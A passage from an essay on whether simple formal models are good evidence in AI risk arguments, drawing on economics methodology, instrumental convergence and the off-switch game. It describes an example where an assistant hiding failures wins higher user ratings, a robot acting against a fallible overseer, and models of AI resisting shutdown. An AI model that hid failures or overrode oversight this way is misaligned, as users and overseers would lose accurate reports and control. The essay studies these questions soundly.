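There are also many candidate causes, and a theorist who wants to know how ten of them interact has 45 pairs to examine and more than a thousand combinations in all. The missing banks are obvious now, but before the crisis many economists were more worried that America's trade deficit would lead to a collapse of the dollar. If they had added the cause that worried them most, they might have built a more complicated model that still had no banks.

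AI researchers can run controlled experiments more easily than economists can. Pfleiderer points out that economists rarely get clean experiments, and nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis with different banks. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code with and without an innocent reason for it, and compared the results. Researchers can use such experiments to learn which small failures training causes and what makes them more common, but they still have to argue that a large failure would have the same causes.

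### What simple models are still good for

Some people who worry about AI will reply that their case never depended on these theorems, and the dates support them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that many AI systems would seek resources, and Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012, years before Turner and colleagues proved anything about it. According to Thorstad, theorists turned to formal proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people.

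A flaw in a theorem doesn't make the informal arguments any stronger or weaker. But anyone who says this can't also cite the theorem as support. Informal arguments rest on assumptions too, and these can be harder to see. For example, Bostrom goes from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it, and Thorstad questions that step.

A simple model can also refute a claim of safety without predicting anything. Suppose a developer says that an assistant must be doing good work because users rate it highly. In the software installer example, the policy of hiding failures looked best to the user but was worse than reporting them. This one case shows that high ratings don't guarantee good work. It doesn't have to be typical, as long as it meets the conditions in the developer's claim. It would not refute the weaker claim that high ratings usually go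 with good work, because that depends on how common such cases are.

In *Models in search of targets*, Gelfert (2018) argues that exploration should count as a purpose of models, alongside explanation and prediction. His case study is Alan Turing's 1952 mathematical model, in which two chemicals that react and spread at different speeds can turn an almost even mixture into regular spots or stripes. Turing didn't know of any chemicals that did this in an embryo, and chemists didn't produce such a pattern in the laboratory until about 1990. The model was useful in the meantime because it gave people something definite to look for. Theorists can defend a model of an AI system resisting shutdown in the same way.

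The remaining defence of simple models is that richer ones can fit almost any story. Pfleiderer calls choosing assumptions to get a desired result "theoretical cherry-picking", by analogy with selecting convenient data. He adds that a doubtful assumption is easier to spot in a simple model than among the many assumptions of a complicated one. Testing a model's predictions gives limited protection against cherry-picking when there are few data. Pfleiderer jokes that one could find a formula that predicts American inflation from the average height of the previous year's male Oscar winners. Among 1,000 formulas that predict at random whether inflation will rise or fall each year, about 31 will be right five years in a row.

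This objection conflicts with the demand for models that represent every cause in an argument. A reasonable compromise is to keep the simple model, add only the cause in dispute, and report the results with and without it. In the off-switch game, a robot that was 99 per cent confident switched from deferring to acting once the overseer was given a 5 per cent error rate. Only that number had changed, so anyone who disputes the result can focus on the error rate.
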